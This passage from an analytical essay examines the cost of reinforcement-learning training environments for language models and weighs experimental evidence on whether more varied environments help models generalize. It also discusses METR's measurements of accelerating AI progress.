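The $15 is what customers then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the true cost because a lab could have sold the computing time at that price. In their experience, rollouts on frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, and Erdil and colleagues expected that to increase fivefold within a year. If a lab uses a task five times, across research and final training runs, the total comes to $2,400.

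Mechanize argues that paying only $100 for a task that uses $2,400 of compute would be a false economy, because a poor task wastes the compute. It predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the direction of the argument but thought the prediction for the average environment was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. He estimated that a long rollout costs 10 cents to $1, because many tasks are short and developers pay perhaps a third of the list price for their own compute. He also expected laboratories to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the compute used to train on them, because they had an established way to buy more compute, while spending on good environments is hard to increase quickly.

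Erdil and colleagues' total falls to $600 with 16 rollouts per question, the number DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, instead of 64. Long replication tasks raise the cost. If each rollout cost as much as the gotree run, a task used five times with 16 rollouts each time would cost about $20,000.

| Estimate | Cost per rollout | Rollouts over the task's life | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
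| The same, with groups of 16 | $7.50 | 80 | $600 |
| Greenblatt | $0.10–$1 | 100–1,000 | $10–$1,000 |
| A program like gotree, with groups of 16 | $251 | 80 | about $20,000 |

Greenblatt's figures are more convincing for a typical task in 2025, while the essay's reasoning becomes stronger as tasks get longer. But the essay doesn't establish how much to spend on tasks. Good tasks and compute are more valuable together, which is a reason to increase both, but the best split might be one dollar of tasks for every ten of compute, or equal amounts. The answer depends on how much a model's results improve with better tasks, and Erdil and colleagues give no measurements of this.

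### Abundant tasks or expensive ones?

The August essay is hard to reconcile with the June essay. In June, Mechanize's founders hoped to produce a huge number of tasks from existing software. In August, they predicted that labs would move from automatically generated tasks to experts who spend months crafting each one. The two are compatible if existing programs provide the raw material and experts turn it into good tasks. Dataconomy described Mechanize as focusing on a small number of high-fidelity environments.

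The conflict over cost is more serious. If laboratories followed the August advice and spent about as much on a task as on its compute, the June essay's assumption that compute makes up most of the cost of training would no longer hold. By Epoch AI's estimate for gotree, 10,000 continuous years of work would equal 130,000 to 1.1 million programs of that size. At $2,400 each, the programs would cost $300 million to $2.6 billion, while the compute for a single run would cost about $1.1 billion at DeepSeek's prices.

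Finding that many suitable programs may be difficult too. MirrorCode gets 132 public tasks from 22 programs by asking for each program in six languages, but this adds much less variety than 132 different programs would. Many candidates may also prove unusable. According to Kourabi and Patel, a pipeline that collects bug fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub began with 450,000 proposed changes and turned under 5% of them into usable tasks, 21,336 in total.

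Reports from 2026 suggest that laboratories buy handmade environments and also generate tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, and believed that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen of them. A copy of a website in which agents can practise often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. If a laboratory set 100 tasks on one copy, the copy would add only $200 to the cost of each task. DeepSeek used a cheaper method, training its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted automatically from GitHub, and Kourabi and Patel expect other laboratories to use similar methods.

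Estimates of Anthropic's total spending on environments differ widely. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The investment firm Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use. The larger figure describes a plan and may cover more kinds of environment. Neither figure gives a price per task, so the prediction of a few thousand dollars remains unconfirmed.

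### Have laboratories adopted it?

The rise from about 30% to 56% on MirrorCode is not evidence of replication training, because it could come from RL on other coding tasks, better pretraining, or models' improved ability to stay on task for longer. The trade in copied websites is not evidence either, because human developers make the copies and the model learns to use them, for example to order a meal.

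Faraday is a clear case of replication training, but its few hundred tasks involved scientific figures rather than software, and the model was fairly small. Yang and colleagues and Vetto say that program-copying tasks could be used for training, which is weaker evidence than a report that a laboratory has done so. DeepSeek's GitHub tasks used existing software as raw material, as Barnett and colleagues had recommended, but the model had to change a program rather than rebuild it.

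Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on ProgramBench, using a single agent in some tests and several agents working together in others, according to its *System Card* (2026). A laboratory that measures this ability has some reason to train it. The card's short description of the training data lists web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It names no RL tasks of any kind, so the absence of replication tasks is only weak evidence that Anthropic didn't use them.

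## Does training on more environments make a model better at new tasks?

In experiments, training on more environments does make small models better at new tasks, and variety usually helps more than extra practice on the same material. Most of this evidence concerns new environments of a kind the model has trained on, such as the code of a project it has never seen. There is much less evidence that the improvement carries over to a different field of work, and nothing published so far shows the jump in generality that Barnett and colleagues predicted.

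### What counts as new?

The essay's phrase "entirely new tasks" could mean three things. Suppose a model has trained by fixing faults in the hotel-booking program. Fixing a different fault in the same program would be only a new task. Fixing a fault in a program for library loans, with other files and another testing tool, would be a new environment. Preparing a company's accounts would be a new field. Barnett and colleagues expect abilities that are not tied to any particular task, so their forecast depends mostly on how well models do in new fields.

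*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between expanding training by adding attempts, by adding tasks and by adding environments. Under its definition, an environment is new only if it changes what the model can do, what the model sees, how the setting responds, or what feedback the model gets, so renaming the hotels would not qualify. The paper argues a position and reports no experiment, but the definition is useful because developers often advertise how many environments they have, and those environments can differ very little.

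### More of the same

RL reliably improves performance on new tasks in a known environment. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes a program that generates command-line tasks without human help. After RL on these tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.3% of a held-out set, up from 10.7%. The held-out tasks came from the same generator, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model would do in unfamiliar settings. The paper also reports gains on benchmarks that people wrote.

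Adding more problems of the same kind soon stops helping. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a model on 25,000 real programming problems, then repeated the run with 81,000. The gains levelled off early both times.

### Environments, tasks or attempts?

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, made the most thorough comparison so far. They trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, to solve maths problems with a Python tool, repair software, and use websites and apps. In each series of runs, they increased one quantity 32-fold and held the others fixed. For example, when they went from 8 environments to 256, they kept the total at about two million rollouts, so the model got 1/32 as much practice in each environment.

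They fitted the results to a power law:

**L = K × D^(−α) + L∞**

L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, so it is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer. D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts. L∞ is the part of L that would remain however large D became. Each doubling of D multiplies the rest of L by 2^(−α), so with an exponent α of 0.41, a doubling removes about a quarter of it.

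| What increases | Exponent | Removed by each doubling | Increase needed to remove half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.11 | 7% | about 550 times |
| Distinct worlds | 0.44 | 26% | 4.8 times |
| Structure of an environment | 0.28 | 18% | 12 times |
| Content only | 0.07 | 5% | about 20,000 times |

The three largest exponents come from the 8-billion-weight model on maths. Environments ranked above tasks, and tasks above attempts, in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject that He and colleagues tested.

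The figure of 0.41 is easy to misread because the maths environments all use a Python tool and differ in details such as whether the tool remembers variables between calls or cuts off long outputs. He and his colleagues call these differences of structure. They use "world" to mean a separate software project, app or website with its own contents and rules. Where they could vary worlds and structure separately, the exponent was 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structure. It was 0.07 when they changed only the starting data and kept the same tools and rules.

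In replication training, each new program to copy would probably count as a new world, while copying the same program in another language would at most change the structure. The essay's plan to draw on thousands of existing programs therefore makes sense within software.

### How far to trust the exponents

Some of the paper's own success rates don't fit its exponents. In a preliminary series on maths, going from 64 environments to 256 raised success from 28.1% to 31.2%. With an exponent of 0.41 and the L∞ that He and colleagues report, success should have reached about 47%. In the same series, a fourfold increase in environments added 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for tasks and 5.2 for attempts. These runs were meant to find where further increases stop mattering, so they may cover the flatter part of each curve, but 64 to 256 environments is within the range of the main experiment.

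Another of their experiments is more convincing because it needs no fitted curve. They kept the number of environments at 64 and the computing budget constant, but divided the 64 differently. At one extreme, the model trained on a single software project in 64 structural variants. At the other, it trained on eight projects in eight variants each. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| | 1 world, 64 variants | 2 worlds, 32 variants | 4 worlds, 16 variants | 8 worlds, 8 variants |
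|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 18.0 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 26.1 |
| Apps | 28.1 | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| Websites | 24.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 | not tested |

The software test used 12 projects that were not used in training, and each of the hardest app tasks required at least one unseen app, so these rows measure success in new environments. The website test was easier because it used new tasks on sites that also supplied training tasks. None of the three tests measures success in a field that was absent from training.

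Successive doublings of the number of software projects produced gains of 4.4, 2.8 and 0.9 points. Part of the slowdown may come from the design, since each doubling also halves the number of variants per project. Still, the last doubling added little, and the experiment stops at eight projects. Even the widest software series had only 11, far fewer than the thousands of environments proposed in the essay.

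The difference in scale is even larger. The largest runs in which He and colleagues compared ways of dividing a budget used about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the RL run in the essay would need roughly eight million times as much. They did not test frontier models, and they claim only that the order of the exponents holds, not their values. In the largest runs, their recommended mix of environments, tasks and attempts reached 51.3%, compared with 42.9% when nearly all the budget went to extra attempts. They estimate that this gain is equivalent to using up to 1.7 times as much compute, which is useful but far smaller than the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

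New environments may also not be worth buying at current prices. For runs of this size, He and colleagues calculate that a new environment is the best use of money only if it costs less than about $40. They suspect that a software project with working tests already costs more. A copied website costs $20,000, far above that limit. A frontier laboratory spends far more on each run, so its limit would presumably be much higher, but nobody has published the calculation.

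### Diminishing returns

Several other studies increased the number of environments in which a model uses software tools to look up or change records. Their tests mostly involve unfamiliar tools, so they too measure success in new environments of a known kind. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 environments made the model much worse, probably because it adapted too closely to them. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists two more projects, with 191 and 400 environments, in which results improved as the number grew.

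*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scaled training furthest, to 1,978 environments. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all of them. Most of the large gains came before 500 environments, and the score kept rising more slowly after that.

The improvement was less broad than that average suggests. About half of the average gain came from one web search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The 18.4% starting figure also matches the original Qwen3 model's scores, but Dong and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 40,000 examples of a stronger model's work before RL began. Some of the rise from zero environments may therefore come from those examples. The comparison between 500 and 1,978 environments is less affected by this problem, and returns were already shrinking over that range.

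*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports diminishing returns. Going from 50 environments to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85, but this is weak evidence because the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. The paper's comparison with rival methods is more informative. An 8-billion-weight model trained on its 85 environments scored 33.4% on average, against 32.7% with a rival set of 191 and 28.7% with the 526 from *Agent World Model*. The methods differ in other ways too, but evidently training on more environments doesn't always produce a better model.

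RL contributed only part of the improvement in *EnvFactory*. When Xu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning and trained the same model with RL alone, its score rose from 41.3% to 44.4% on a test of tool use over several turns, but fell from 32.3% to 29.1% on a test of customer service.

### Can an environment do harm?

*Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, found that training on more environments might make a model better at new tasks. The researchers built two sets of practice websites, one shallow and one deep, and tested the trained models on two real sites. In a shallow website, the tasks are short and self-contained. In a deep one, an early choice affects what the model can do later. For example, the number of guests in a booking determines which rooms are available.

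On the recipe site Allrecipes, the original model succeeded on 80% of tasks. Training on shallow websites lowered this to 75%, while training on deep ones raised it to 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, training on shallow websites left the score at 48%, while training on deep ones raised it to 65%.

The finding that shallow environments are worse than no training is based on one site with a few dozen tasks, where a difference of five percentage points is about two tasks. The model also learned by copying a stronger model's successful attempts rather than by RL. The gain from depth on Hugging Face, about six tasks out of 37, is more persuasive. Pandya and colleagues decline to estimate how much depth is worth.

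Their larger experiment supports He and colleagues' conclusion about the value of variety. With a fixed set of environments, increasing demonstrations from 6,400 to 20,000 barely changed the score on one collection of real websites (54.8% to 55.6%) and lowered it on another (40.1% to 37.2%). Adding environments kept raising the score on the first collection.

### The brittleness the essay assumed

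*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) supplies the experiment on brittleness that the essay lacked. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and decides how much of the earlier conversation it still sees. Bai and colleagues trained models on office and research tasks, using either a single harness or 18 variants. They then tested the models on other tasks inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which none of the models had trained with.

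The models trained with varied harnesses did better than those trained with a single harness in all 12 comparisons, which covered two models, two RL algorithms and three benchmarks. In two of the 12, the model trained with a single harness did worse than before training. In one of those two, on a benchmark of professional work, the smaller model scored 6.8% before training, 5.8% after RL with one harness, and 14.8% after RL with many.

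This supports the essay's claim that narrow training can fail to help when the environment changes, and more varied training at least partly fixes the problem. But the narrowly trained model still improved in the other ten comparisons, so "brittle" is too strong a description in general. The tasks also stayed similar in kind, so this experiment doesn't show that a model can learn a new occupation.

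### From code to mathematics

The best evidence on new fields comes from Sancaktar and colleagues. They gave one model 20,000 problems from a single environment, where it had to write a function that turns given inputs into given outputs. They gave a second model 5,000 problems from each of four environments: writing such functions, predicting a function's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test.

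The model trained in four environments did better on two mathematics benchmarks, although its training contained no maths problems as such. Both models were trained on the same number of problems, so volume can't explain the result. On programming, the second model succeeded slightly less often on its first attempt but more often when allowed ten attempts.

This is real transfer, meaning improvement outside the material used for training, but the two fields are similar. Predicting what a function will return and solving a maths problem both require careful step-by-step calculation, and a computer can check the answers to both. Pretraining had also included a great deal of mathematics. Practice with varied code may have made the model better at using what it had already learned, which would be valuable but wouldn't show that RL can give a model skills in a field it has learned little about.

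Dong and colleagues report broader transfer. Their model, trained to use tools and databases, improved on benchmarks of software repair, web research and mathematics. But a rival model trained on 191 tool environments scored lower on two of the programming benchmarks than it had before that training, so transfer isn't guaranteed. Again, the initial fine-tuning on a stronger model's work may have caused the gains. No study here tests transfer from tasks that a script can score to work such as negotiating or managing people, which would matter most for the larger hopes expressed in the essay.

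GPT-3 was notable for its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, but the studies above mostly report how often a trained model succeeds. A model could score well on that measure without being any quicker to adapt. A test of the equivalent ability in RL would put a model into an unfamiliar environment several times, let it keep notes on what happened, and measure whether broader training makes it improve faster from one attempt to the next.

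### Should we expect a jump?

In September 2025, Greenblatt, who had also questioned Mechanize's figures for the cost of tasks, argued against expecting better RL environments to soon push progress well above its previous trend. Some people expected this because they believed laboratories had so far scaled up RL with poor environments. Greenblatt replied that laboratories had been improving their environments all along, so the trend already included the benefit of those improvements, and further ones might be needed just to keep it going.

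Greenblatt's argument is a good answer to the general claim, but it doesn't refute the essay, because it concerns the speed of progress, while Barnett and colleagues predicted a change in what models can do. Both could be right if models became steadily more general as environments improved. His argument would also be weaker if laboratories had improved the quality of their environments without making them much more varied, because the trend would then not include the benefit of variety.

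The experiments on small models give him some support, since most show diminishing gains as environments are added. *Agent World Model* comes closest to showing a threshold: training on 10 environments made the model worse, while training on 100 made it better. If frontier models have a similar threshold, the leading laboratories have probably passed it, since OpenAI alone had bought hundreds of copied websites by January 2026. A threshold at a much larger number is possible, but the published curves show no sign of one.

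Progress since then has been faster than the old trend. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024, and that the best model's was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a longest time horizon of 27 hours among public models. At the old rate, the longest time horizon would have reached only about seven hours by then.

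Progress has been faster than the seven-month trend, so anyone who took Greenblatt to mean that the trend would hold would have been wrong. But the increase from one hour to 27 is nearly five doublings, or about one every four months, which looks more like a faster steady trend than a single jump. METR's newer tasks are harder, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, for which RL environments are easiest to build, so longer time horizons on them are what one would expect if models succeed in new environments of a known kind. METR does report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which is more favorable to the essay's argument, but the improvement alone doesn't show what training caused it.

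A separate METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), offers a different explanation for the acceleration. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version.

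Even if METR is right, environments may have played a part. AI agents can write tests, repair faulty tasks and turn existing programs into training material, so some of their help with research may have improved the models by producing more and better environments. They can also improve training algorithms, find errors in code and run more experiments, none of which requires new environments. METR's estimate doesn't separate these two kinds of help.

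For the same reason, the progress of frontier models can't simply be credited to environment diversity. Besides the environments, a lab may change the pretraining data, model size, RL algorithm, harness and compute from one model to the next. Labs also rarely disclose how many environments they use or how much these differ. To isolate the effect of diversity, a lab would have to train copies of the same frontier model with equal RL compute, some in a few kinds of environment and some in many, then test them all in a field that none had trained in. No leading lab appears to have published such a comparison.
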